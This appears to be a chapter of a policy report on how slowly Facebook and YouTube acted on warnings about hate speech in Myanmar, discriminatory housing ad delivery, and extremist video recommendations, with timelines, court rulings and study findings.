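Nobody in Myanmar had the kind of authority over Facebook that let an inspector general question Chicago's police about their scores, or a data protection regulator give London's police a binding order. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers, campaigners and entrepreneurs who knew the country told Facebook's staff that people were using the site to spread hatred of Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine. In August 2017, after Rohingya insurgents attacked police posts, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove about 700,000 Rohingya out of the country. Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it had not done enough.

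Facebook spread through Myanmar quickly. In 2012 only 1.1% of the population used the internet. The government opened the phone market to foreign companies in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) puts the number of Facebook users at 1.2 million in 2014 and 18 million in 2018. Many of them used no other site.

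### Who warned Facebook, and when

This report counts the delay from Aela Callan's meeting with a Facebook vice president in November 2013 because their emails survive. Htaike Htaike Aung, a digital rights campaigner from Myanmar, had already raised concerns at internet governance conferences in Baku in 2012 and in Bali in October 2013. Several Facebook policy executives attended the Bali discussion.

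| Date | Who gave the warning | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Aela Callan, an Australian filmmaker studying at Stanford | Elliott Schrage, vice president of communications and public policy |
| Early 2014 | Callan and Htaike Htaike Aung | Facebook's "compassion team" |
| March–December 2014 | Matt Schissler, a researcher | Facebook officials, in calls and online messages |
| March 2015 | Schissler | More than a dozen employees at headquarters |
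| May 2015 | David Madden, founder of a technology hub in Yangon | About a dozen employees in person, including the policy official Mia Garlick, and others by video |

Schrage referred Callan to Facebook's project for extending internet access and to two other officials. Callan told Reuters that he never connected her to "anyone inside Facebook who could deal with the actual problem". Schissler and other activists sent specific examples, including a page whose name called for the genocide of Muslims, which Facebook removed. In a talk two years and three months before the army's campaign began, Madden compared Facebook's possible role in Myanmar to that of radio in the Rwandan genocide.

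People with more official standing also had trouble reaching Facebook. A former US ambassador to Myanmar told Devex, a news outlet on international development, that he had tried and failed to get an appointment with the company's representatives. In July 2014, a false rumor that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman set off riots in Mandalay, in which two men died. Myanmar's government could not reach Facebook and briefly blocked the site. Company staff then visited the country for the first time and returned about twice a year until 2018, according to the Toda Peace Institute. Facebook agreed to take the government's reports by email, but Chris Tun, the consultant who arranged the meetings, found that officials had to translate the posts into English first.

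### Too few people who could read Burmese

Messages from Facebook employees show that in 2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking reviewer, a contractor in Dublin, for 1.2 million users. In 2015 it had about four for 7.3 million users, or one for every 1.8 million, so user growth had outpaced hiring. By June 2018 about 60 reviewers covered 18 million users, or one for every 300,000.

Facebook depended heavily on users to report hateful posts, but for years the reporting tool was only in English. Reviewers in Manila sent posts back to Facebook because they knew no Burmese. Even a successful report could take weeks. Facebook rejected a complaint about a post that showed a photograph of an aid worker and called him a traitor to the nation. Activists complained for another six weeks before Facebook explained that the user had reported the photograph and not the words above it.

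Software did little to help Facebook detect hate speech, partly because of the way computers displayed Burmese fonts. Facebook's translation tool turned a call to kill every Muslim in Myanmar into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar," though the company said it used a different system to detect hate speech. Facebook could have had more human reviewers read the posts.

The evidence that Facebook failed to enforce its own rules is strong because it comes from the company's own messages, former reviewers and posts that anyone could inspect. In August 2018, Reuters and a human rights center at the University of California, Berkeley found more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments and images still online, some of them six years old. The evidence cannot show how many attacks a faster response would have prevented.

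### Ranking by engagement

The second suspected cause is how Facebook ranked posts. Rohingya refugees who sued the company allege that from 2009 its algorithm prioritized posts that drew many likes, comments and shares. Hateful posts drew more of these, so the algorithm showed them to more people, and the people who wrote them learned to write more.

A small difference in how often people react to posts can have a large effect on how far the posts spread, even if the algorithm uses no information about their content. In a hypothetical example, Facebook shows a recipe and a false rumor to 100 people each. 4% of viewers react to the recipe and 12% to the rumor, and each reaction leads to ten more views of the post. The recipe gets 40 views in the second round and 16 in the third, and its total levels off at about 167. The rumor gets 120 and then 144, and after five rounds it has had about 744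 views and is still spreading.

The activists could see the hateful posts but not how Facebook ranked them. According to Reuters, their warnings were about the posts and Facebook's failure to remove them. Most of the evidence about ranking became public in 2021, when former employee Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents.

In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International uses Facebook's internal research to argue that the company's algorithms amplified hatred of the Rohingya. In 2016, company researchers wrote that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. A 2020 document discussed a video of U Wirathu, a monk known for anti-Muslim speeches. More than 70% of the video's views came after Facebook suggested it to people who had watched something else.

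The documents make it likely that ranking gave hateful posts a larger audience in Myanmar, but they do not measure the effect in 2017. The 2016 research was not about Myanmar, and the analysis of the video came three years after the army's campaign. A better test would use Facebook's records to compare what users in Rakhine saw in 2017 with what they would have seen if posts had been listed by date. Amnesty International notes that the United Nations fact-finding mission on Myanmar recommended an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence.

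There are also reasons to doubt that ranking was decisive. In 2012, when almost nobody in Myanmar was online, violence in Rakhine killed scores of people and displaced 140,000. The army was also spreading hatred deliberately. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) examined 43 Facebook pages run by or linked to the military in its judgment of November 19, 2026. *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar's Genocide. What About Facebook?* (Solomon, 2026) reports that the page of the commander-in-chief's office had about 2.9 million followers, and that 36 of the pages published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech in the second half of 2017. A page with that many followers could reach a large audience even without a ranking that favored anger.

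The ICJ ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. It counted the military's online campaign as circumstantial evidence of intent and found that the campaign, together with discriminatory laws, had created an atmosphere conducive to the violence. By 14 votes to one, it rejected the claim that the posts themselves were direct and public incitement to genocide. These findings support the view that Facebook posts contributed to the violence, but they do not show how much of the posts' reach was due to the algorithm.

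### Facebook's response

In March 2018, UN investigators said that social media had played a "determining role" in Myanmar. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then told an interviewer that the company's systems had detected and removed inflammatory messages the previous September. Six organizations from Myanmar, including Madden's, replied, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologized.

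Days later, at hearings in the US Congress, he said Facebook would add dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers, work with local groups to remove the accounts of "specific hate figures", and have a team make unspecified product changes. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that he announced these steps only after extensive press coverage. The Senate hearing was mainly about Facebook's misuse of personal data and Russian interference in the 2016 US election, so a scandal unrelated to Myanmar helped bring him before the senators.

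In August 2018 Garlick, who had heard Madden's talk in 2015, told Reuters that Facebook had been "too slow to respond" to the concerns of civil society groups and academics. On August 27, a year after the army's campaign began, the company removed the commander-in-chief's page. The UN mission called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" in its full report that September, according to the documentary program Frontline.

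Facebook had meanwhile paid BSR (2018), a nonprofit that advises companies on human rights, for an independent assessment. BSR consulted about 60 people between May and September and kept editorial control. Facebook published the assessment on November 5. Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, accepted on the company's behalf that before 2018 it had not been "doing enough" to prevent people from using the site to incite violence. He added that BSR thought Facebook was now taking the right corrective action.

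Facebook said it had more than 60 Myanmar language experts by June 2018 and planned to have at least 100 by the end of the year. In a statement quoted by Global Voices, an international network of writers, the company said it had found 52% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar that spring before anyone reported it. This figure does not measure how much hate speech Facebook missed. If users post 10,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 1,000, of which it found 520 before anyone reported them, the figure is 52% even though 90% of the messages are still online. In 2020 the company said it had begun giving UN investigators data it had preserved in 2018.

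Most of these measures dealt with the shortage of reviewers and the failure to remove posts. The promised product changes might have altered the ranking, but Zuckerberg's plan included no definite commitment to change it.

| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Callan's warning to Facebook's rules in Burmese | November 2013 – September 2015 | 1 year, 10 months |
| Callan's warning to army's campaign | November 2013 – August 2017 | 3 years, 9 months |
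| Callan's warning to Zuckerberg's plan | November 2013 – April 2018 | 4 years, 5 months |
| Zuckerberg's plan to 60 reviewers | April – June 2018 | 2 months |
| Callan's warning to Facebook's formal admission | November 2013 – November 2018 | 5 years |

Within two years, Facebook had translated its reporting tool and rules and hired a few reviewers, which it could call a response. But these changes were far too small for a site adding millions of users a year, so the April 2018 plan is a better date for uptake. That plan was also the first clear acknowledgement of the problem, so almost all of the delay came before Facebook recognized it, and deciding to act added no time.

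A Facebook vice president heard the warning in person in 2013, so ignorance explains little of that delay. The people who listened to the activists apparently lacked the authority or the desire to spend much on Myanmar. Once Zuckerberg made a public commitment, the company had dozens of reviewers at work within two months.

### Claims for compensation

Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh asked Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay for education in their camps. Meta refused, and by 2022 it had provided no effective remedy, according to Amnesty International.

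In 2021 a Rohingya woman sued in California for at least $150 billion on behalf of herself and others, and a second plaintiff later joined her. They argued that Facebook was a defective product. The trial court dismissed the case because they had missed a two-year time limit. Counted from August 2017, the limit expired in August 2019, well before Haugen disclosed the internal documents.

A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, upheld the dismissal in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* on April 28, 2026, but for a different reason. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. The judges held that choosing which posts to show people is part of publishing. The algorithm had treated anti-Rohingya posts like any others, so in their view Meta had not helped create the illegal content. The plaintiffs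 wanted the court to apply Myanmar's law, but their own expert could find no case there against a social media company.

The plaintiffs' complaint about the English-only reporting tool might have had a better chance, because in 2025 the same court had allowed a claim about a faulty reporting system to proceed despite Section 230. But their lawyers mentioned the tool only once in their opening brief and did not defend the argument in their reply, so the judges refused to consider it. They therefore decided the case on the complaint about ranking, for which the evidence was weaker.

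All three judges thought that their court had stretched Section 230 too far. Two of them would treat a recommendation as the company's own message, which the law does not protect. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, objects that promoting some material over the rest is central to what publishers do. He also notes that the appeals court never ruled on the time limit for suing, so the plaintiffs could win on Section 230 and still lose the case. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request in June (Curley 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Five years after the suit began, no court has ordered Meta to pay them anything.

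### Why no regulator acted

The Rohingya could not turn to their own government. Myanmar has denied most of them citizenship, and by 2017 its army was running the online campaign against them. The government could block Facebook, as it did in 2014, but had no practical way to make a company in California hire reviewers or change how it ranked posts.

In the United States, Section 230 protected Facebook from most legal claims over its users' posts. Members of Congress could question Zuckerberg, but people in Myanmar did not elect them. The European Union later regulated recommender systems, but only for services offered to people in the EU.

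International bodies had authority over Myanmar but not over Meta. The UN mission could investigate and make recommendations, and the ICJ could rule on how the army had used Facebook. Meta was not a party to the ICJ case because only states can be.

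## Housing advertisements on Facebook

The Fair Housing Act of 1968, which applied to housing ads on Facebook, makes it illegal in the United States to publish an ad for a home that indicates a preference based on race, religion, sex, national origin or certain other grounds. In October 2016, reporters found that Facebook let advertisers exclude people by ethnic group. Within two weeks, the company promised to stop this for housing ads, but the exclusions still worked a year later. The software that chooses who sees each ad could also favor some groups over others, and Facebook did not change that until January 2023.

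### Fifteen minutes to approve an ad

Facebook let advertisers choose which users to include in an ad's audience and which to exclude. They could choose by "ethnic affinity", which Facebook assigned to users based on the pages and posts they had liked. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, bought an ad aimed at house hunters and excluded users with an African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinity. Facebook approved the ad 15 minutes later. ProPublica published the result on October 28, 2016, and this report counts the delay between warning and policy on ad targeting from that date.

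ProPublica had placed the ad in Facebook's housing categories, but clarified that day that it was not for a home. The test showed that Facebook's checks were weak, but did not show that any landlord had exploited them. Facebook replied that its policies prohibited discrimination and that excluding a group can be legitimate. For example, an advertiser might leave Hispanic users out of a campaign in English to compare it with one in Spanish. That makes sense for most products, but Facebook offered the same options to people advertising to house hunters. Newspapers had already dealt with the problem. After losing a Fair Housing Act lawsuit in 1989, the New York Times agreed to review its ads, and by 2016 its software was rejecting phrases such as "whites only" and flagging subtler ones for staff to check.

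On November 11, Facebook said advertisers could no longer filter audiences by ethnicity for housing, job or credit ads, according to *Facebook tweaks race-based ad targeting policy* (2016). It would also make advertisers promise not to discriminate, Fortune (2016) reported. In February 2017 it announced better enforcement, according to the real estate news site Inman (2017).

ProPublica tried again that November with dozens of ads for rental housing. It asked Facebook to exclude groups including African Americans, Jews, mothers of high school students and people interested in wheelchair ramps (Brasuell, 2017, *Facebook Still Allowing Discriminatory Housing Ads*). Gizmodo reported that Facebook approved such ads within minutes. The company called this "a failure in our enforcement", according to Jewish News' *Facebook still lets ads discriminate against Jews and other minorities*.

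Facebook had kept the ethnic options available to advertisers and relied on catching the housing ads that used them. By November 29, 2017, it had decided to disable the options for excluding these groups from any ad until it could prevent misuse, a step it could have taken 13 months earlier. Its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, told members of Congress about the decision in a letter quoted by Fortune (2017).

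### Proxies and the 2019 settlement

Fair housing groups sued Facebook in 2018. They and ProPublica found that Facebook by then blocked advertisers from excluding people by race, but still let them exclude people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. Advertisers could use such an interest as a proxy for ethnicity.

Facebook settled this and related lawsuits in March 2019. Meta's *Special Ad Categories* sets out the resulting rules. Advertisers must say whether an ad offers housing, a job or credit. If it does, they cannot target it by sex, age or ZIP code, and any area they select must cover at least a 15-mile radius. Facebook also removed targeting options that appeared to relate to a protected group. The rules have applied to new ads since December 4, 2019.

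The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had meanwhile opened its own case. In a complaint of August 13, 2018, cited in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, HUD objected to Facebook's targeting options and to how the company delivered housing ads. After an investigation, HUD formally charged Facebook on March 28, 2019, with violating the Fair Housing Act. Facebook answered that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated.

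### How delivery can skew an audience

Targeting determines who may see an ad, and delivery determines who actually does. When Facebook has space for an ad on someone's screen, it holds an auction among the ads whose targeting includes that person. It ranks each one by this formula:

total value = bid × predicted chance that the person responds + quality score

Suppose a landlord bids $1 per click and, for simplicity, the quality score is zero. Facebook predicts a 5% chance that one user will click and a 3% chance that another will, so the ad is worth 5 cents for the first user and 3 cents for the second. If the best rival ad is worth 4 cents for each of them, only the first user sees the landlord's ad, because of a small difference in predicted interest. If such differences correlate with race, the ad's audience will also differ by race, even though the landlord excluded nobody. This could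 be illegal even if nobody intended it, because the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested how Facebook delivers ads by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads as ordinary paying customers. To test the effect of an ad's content, they changed only the text, picture and link, and ran the ads at the same time with the same audience, budget and bidding strategy.

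Facebook reports the sex and region of the people an ad reaches, but not their race. The researchers inferred race using North Carolina's voter records, which include it. They uploaded a list of white voters from some regions, such as Raleigh, and Black voters from others, such as Charlotte, so that a viewer's region indicated their race. They ran each housing ad a second time with the regions swapped, in case people in Charlotte wanted different homes from people in Raleigh. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, so the researchers could not assign a race to them.

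Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90% male and more than 70% white, while ads for janitor jobs reached one that was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. Housing ads showed little skew by sex but considerable skew by race. The researchers estimated that 73% of the people who saw ads for luxury rentals were Black, compared with 51% for cheap houses for sale. An ad that only linked to Google also reached an audience that was roughly 72% Black, so a high figure was normal for the lists used for targeting. The evidence of skew is the 22-point gap between two housing ads with identical targeting.

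The researchers also tested whether Facebook was learning from users' clicks or classifying the ads in advance. They made pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but software could still read the image. When the ads were targeted at the whole country, those with hidden pictures of stereotypically male interests reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with 45% for those with stereotypically female ones. Facebook's software had apparently classified the pictures itself.

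An ad's budget also affected who saw it. In a separate test, the same ad's audience was over 55% male on the lowest budgets and under 45% male on the highest, probably because women cost more to reach.

Ali and colleagues wrote all the ads themselves, so their results cannot show how skewed a typical landlord's audience was or whether anyone missed a home because of it. The results do weaken Facebook's Section 230 defense, which rested partly on the claim that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". In the experiments, the researchers made identical choices about the audience, and Facebook's software produced the differences in who saw the ads.

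### The 2022 settlement

The housing department referred its case to the Justice Department, which sued Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, on June 21, 2022. The two sides had already agreed on a settlement, which a court approved six days later. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act. Even in 2017, when its revenue was $36 billion, the company took in more than that every two minutes.

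The changes to Meta's advertising system mattered more. For housing ads, Meta stopped using a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's chosen audience. It also had to build what it called the Variance Reduction System, which *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

The system compares an ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone who was shown the ad. For each audience, the system calculates the share of ad views that went to each sex or racial group. It then adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the total. Meta calls the result the variance, though it is not the same as variance in statistics.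 The figures below are invented.

| Group | Eligible audience | Actual audience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 42% | 8 |
| Black | 20% | 32% | 12 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 |

The differences add up to 24 percentage points, and the variance is half of that, 12%. That is the share of the ad's views that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

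When the variance is too high, the system changes the advertiser's bids. In the landlord's auction, it could multiply the bid for the second user by 1.5, which would raise the ad's value for that user to 4.5 cents and beat the rival ad. The system uses a numerical summary of each user to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the audiences closer together. It does not receive any individual's race or sex.

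### Whether the system worked

The settlement set targets for the percentage of housing ads whose actual audience varied from the eligible audience by at most 10% or 5%, and the targets rose over time. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the Justice Department accepted, checked the results every four months. The table gives figures from Guidehouse's 2023 and 2024 reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, for ads with more than 1,000 views.

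| Measure | Target, Jan.–Apr. 2023 | Result | Target, May–Aug. 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but Guidehouse calculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and ran no ads of its own. These figures also do not show how many ads would have passed without the new system.

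Imana and colleagues ran the missing comparison by buying pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, hair products and university courses, and labeling one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They could not see the true eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads look closer to the eligible audience than they may have been. But who saw the ads did change. The hair product ad's audience was 60–65% Black without the system and about 43–44% Black with it.

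The system made ad delivery fairer by this measure, but on average the ads with it on reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair product ad, both groups saw it less. These losses were not inevitable, since the researchers got better results by splitting the budget equally among four groups and running a separate campaign for each.

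Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the terms. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfectly balanced, because the measure counts views rather than people. Ads also count equally regardless of how many views they get. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views, so a company could meet an 81% target by correcting only the smaller ads, leaving most views uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this.

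Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, with no binding targets. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55–60% Black, close to the result with no correction. The legal targets probably explain why the system made a bigger difference for housing ads.

### What remains in force

Court oversight ran until June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, and there is no sign that anyone extended it. Public reporting seems to have stopped earlier. The department's case page lists five reports by Guidehouse, the last updated in December 2024, and prosecutors last changed *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* in January 2025.

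Meta still limits targeting for housing ads. It listed the limits in May 2026, and a copy of its advertising policy that ConductAtlas archived on August 11, after the oversight ended, still restricts targeting. It is unclear whether the Variance Reduction System is still running, and an outsider would have to buy more pairs of ads to find out.

### The menu and the algorithm

| Interval | Dates | Length |
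|---|---|---|
| ProPublica's test to Facebook's promise | October 28 – November 11, 2016 | 14 days |
| ProPublica's test to removal of ethnic exclusions | October 2016 – November 2017 | 1 year, 1 month |
| ProPublica's test to wider targeting limits in effect | October 2016 – December 2019 | 3 years, 2 months |
| Housing department's complaint to its charge | August 2018 – March 2019 | 7 months |
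| Charge to settlement | March 2019 – June 2022 | 3 years, 3 months |
| Settlement to new delivery system | June 2022 – January 2023 | 7 months |

The warning about ad delivery took 4 years and 5 months to reach policy, counted from the housing department's complaint. Researchers had already found that ads for science and engineering education reached more men than women, but the complaint was about housing.

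Facebook made its first promise about the ad-targeting menu quickly because anyone with a credit card could repeat ProPublica's test and the law was clear, but the promise was not effective. If the wider limits of 2019 are taken as the endpoint, action on the menu took only 15 months less than action on the ad-delivery algorithm.

The algorithm's secrecy mainly delayed the warning about it, which came almost two years after ProPublica's. The housing department brought a charge only seven months after filing its complaint, and more than four-fifths of the delay came after the charge. Some of that time went into designing a remedy. Meta said it had worked with the department for more than a year, according to RTTNews. But Ali and colleagues had suggested a simpler remedy in 2019, which was to turn off the predictions for housing ads and show them to a random sample of the targeted audience.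 Facebook would have had to give up the predictions that make its ads valuable, whereas deleting an ethnic category from a menu cost it little.

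## YouTube's recommendations and extremist videos

In 2017 and 2018, critics warned that YouTube's recommender system was leading people to false and extremist videos. The company began recommending such videos less often in January 2019, acting much sooner than Facebook did on the delivery of housing ads. But the evidence for the warning was weaker than in Facebook's case. Most later studies found that recommendations rarely took people to extremist channels they did not already follow, though most of those studies used data from after the change.

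### Ranking by expected watch time

In 2012, YouTube began counting how long people watched. Cristos Goodrow, who spent more than a decade building the recommender system, explained the reason in a 2021 YouTube post. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights might click on a promising title and find a fan talking in a bedroom, and the earlier system counted that click as a success. The change immediately cut total views by 20%. The company also had a commercial motive, because longer viewing let it show more ads. It set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day and reached it in October 2016.

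*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described how the system worked by then. According to a summary on The Morning Paper (2016), a blog on computer science research, one model picks a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, using the viewer's watch and search history. A second model estimates how long the viewer would watch each candidate and ranks the candidates by that estimate.

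The second model learns from past occasions when YouTube showed someone a video. Each showing without a click counts once against the video, and each click counts in its favor in proportion to the time watched. The model predicts the ratio of the total in favor to the total against, which is close to the average watch time per showing as long as clicks are rare. The videos below are invented.

| Video | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Minutes watched per click | Predicted minutes per showing |
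|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip with a misleading title | 100 | 2 | 200 ÷ 900 = 0.22 |
| News report | 60 | 5 | 300 ÷ 940 = 0.32 |
| Long conspiracy documentary | 40 | 15 | 600 ÷ 960 = 0.63 |

Ranking videos by watch time instead of clicks can move a documentary above a gossip video, whether or not the documentary is accurate. Critics also expected that someone who finished the documentary would be shown more videos like it and might come to want more extreme ones.

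Goodrow disputed the premise that extreme videos hold people's attention. He wrote that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. These averages only partly address the critics' concern, because the system makes a separate prediction for each viewer, so a video that bores most people could still rank first for the few who like it.

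### The warnings

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the American activist Eli Pariser warned that personalized search results and feeds would mostly show people what they already agreed with. Pariser wrote about personalization in general, so the book is a forerunner of this case, as Harcourt's was for crime prediction. YouTube's critics feared a different harm, that the site was moving people toward extremes rather than reinforcing the views they already held.

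Some warnings came from inside Google, YouTube's owner. Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer who spent three years at Google, worked on the recommender system. He said he had proposed fixes and was told that what mattered was how long people watched, according to Mathew Ingram's *Spotlight on fake news and disinformation turns toward YouTube* (2018). Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, had suggested that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The head of YouTube policy received the proposal, and the company turned it down.

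Zunger's account appeared in an April 2019 Bloomberg investigation based on conversations with more than 20 current and recent employees. The Daily Herald reprinted the investigation as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. In early 2018, one employee grouped "alt-right" videos into a hypothetical category and found that they drew about as much engagement as music, sports or gaming. Managers also rejected a proposal to limit recommendations on the trending page to vetted news sources. A spokeswoman denied that YouTube put engagement first and said it had used viewer surveys in its recommendations since 2017.

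In October 2017, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected a YouTube plan to pay video makers according to engagement. Two people familiar with the discussion told Bloomberg that he thought the plan could worsen filter bubbles, the problem Pariser had described, though a third said he rejected it because it was too complex.

No dated document of Chaslot's or Zunger's internal warnings survives, so this section measures the delay from a public warning. In October 2017, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci tweeted that YouTube's "search and recommender algorithms are misinformation engines", according to VideoNuze, a site about online video.

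Chaslot supplied the first detailed evidence. *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (Lewis, 2018), published in the Guardian on February 2, 2018, described a program he wrote after leaving the company. The program searched for a topic, opened a video and followed the "up next" suggestions through several layers. Chaslot used it to collect 8,000 videos that YouTube recommended in the months before the 2016 US election. Because the program had no viewing history, it recorded what YouTube would recommend to a new viewer who followed every suggestion. It could not show how many people watched those videos or whether the videos changed their minds.

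In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (New York Times, March 10, 2018), Tufekci reported that after she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies for an article, YouTube began to suggest and automatically play white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She concluded that the site "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called her test unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. Tufekci pointed out that Google was reluctant to share the data needed for a better test.

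### The 2019 change

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules, and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were fake miracle cures, flat-earth claims and blatant falsehoods about events such as the September 11 attacks. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still find them through search or in recommendations from channels they subscribed to. Zunger had proposed essentially the same approach. Kelleher (2019) noted in *Up Next* that the announcement came a day after a BuzzFeed feature on the same problem.

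To find borderline videos, YouTube asked outside evaluators to rate a sample. Each video received up to nine opinions, and doctors judged some medical claims. YouTube then trained software to apply similar judgments to the rest. The change began in the United States and, according to Tubefilter (2019), reached the United Kingdom in August 2019. It covered every market by March 2021, according to a YouTube fact sheet.

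In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that US watch time from recommendations of this material had fallen by more than half. By December, YouTube had made more than 30 changes, and its *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put the drop at 70%. That figure compares four weeks in September and October with January, and covers only recommendations from channels the viewer did not subscribe to.

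Total viewing of borderline videos may have fallen by much less than 70%. Suppose people watch 100 hours of these videos, 40 of them through recommendations of channels they do not subscribe to. If those 40 hours drop by 70%, to 12, and the other 60 do not change, the total falls by only 28%. YouTube also decided which videos were borderline, and outsiders could not check the 70% figure.

### Who watches extremist channels

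*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of the years before the change. It covers the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30%, but the number of people whose political viewing was mainly far-right did not grow. If recommendations were pulling people in, far-right videos should have become more common late in a session or in longer sessions, but they did not. Far-right viewers were also about three times as likely as the average user to read far-right news elsewhere on the web.

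Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that 36% of views of far-right videos came directly after another YouTube video, 41% came from outside sites, and 8% came from the YouTube homepage. They grouped the homepage with the other routes, but YouTube chooses the videos there too, so recommendations might have prompted 44% of the views. The same sum gives 51% for mainstream left-leaning channels, so the far right does not seem to have depended unusually heavily on recommendations. However, the records cover only what people watched, not what YouTube offered them.

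*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and West, 2019) analysed more than 72 million comments and found that many people who commented on "alt-right" videos had earlier commented on milder channels, and that the audiences increasingly overlapped. Comments show the order in which people found the channels, but not whether a recommendation, a friend or a search led them there. The researchers also collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019, when YouTube's change to its recommendations had already been under way in the United States for months. In this data, alt-right videos could be reached from the milder channels only through recommendations of channels, not of individual videos.

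For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record what 1,181 consenting Americans watched on YouTube and what the site recommended to them between July and December 2020. Only 6% watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Viewers of these channels tended to have expressed hostility toward women and Black people in surveys two years earlier.

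The researchers also strictly defined the popular idea of a "rabbit hole" in four steps. "Alternative" channels are those that present discredited views as unfairly marginalized.

| Condition (each added to those above) | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moved to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
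| Did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| Did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Although the rate was only one visit in 10,000, 3% of YouTube's roughly 250 million American users would be 7.5 million people. The last two conditions also exclude anyone who had subscribed because of a recommendation years earlier. When people watched an extremist video, 41% of the recommendations beside it led to other extremist channels. In 2020, YouTube rarely introduced people to these channels, but it helped existing viewers find more of them.

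### Why the studies disagree

Tests with bots often find biased recommendations, while studies of real viewers mostly find that people watch what they already like. Both findings can be right. If a bot that accepts every suggestion sees 20 highly partisan videos in 100, the recommendations look biased. But if a real person with the same history would have chosen 30 without them, the recommendations reduced partisan viewing.

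*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared what people watched with what bots watched when they followed YouTube's suggestions. Four bots first watched the same 60 videos from a real person's history. One then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the others followed YouTube's suggestions by fixed rules. The researchers did this for 125 histories from 2021 and 2022, most of them from viewers of far-right channels. On average, the bots that followed suggestions watched videos that were less partisan than the person's, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. When bots switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

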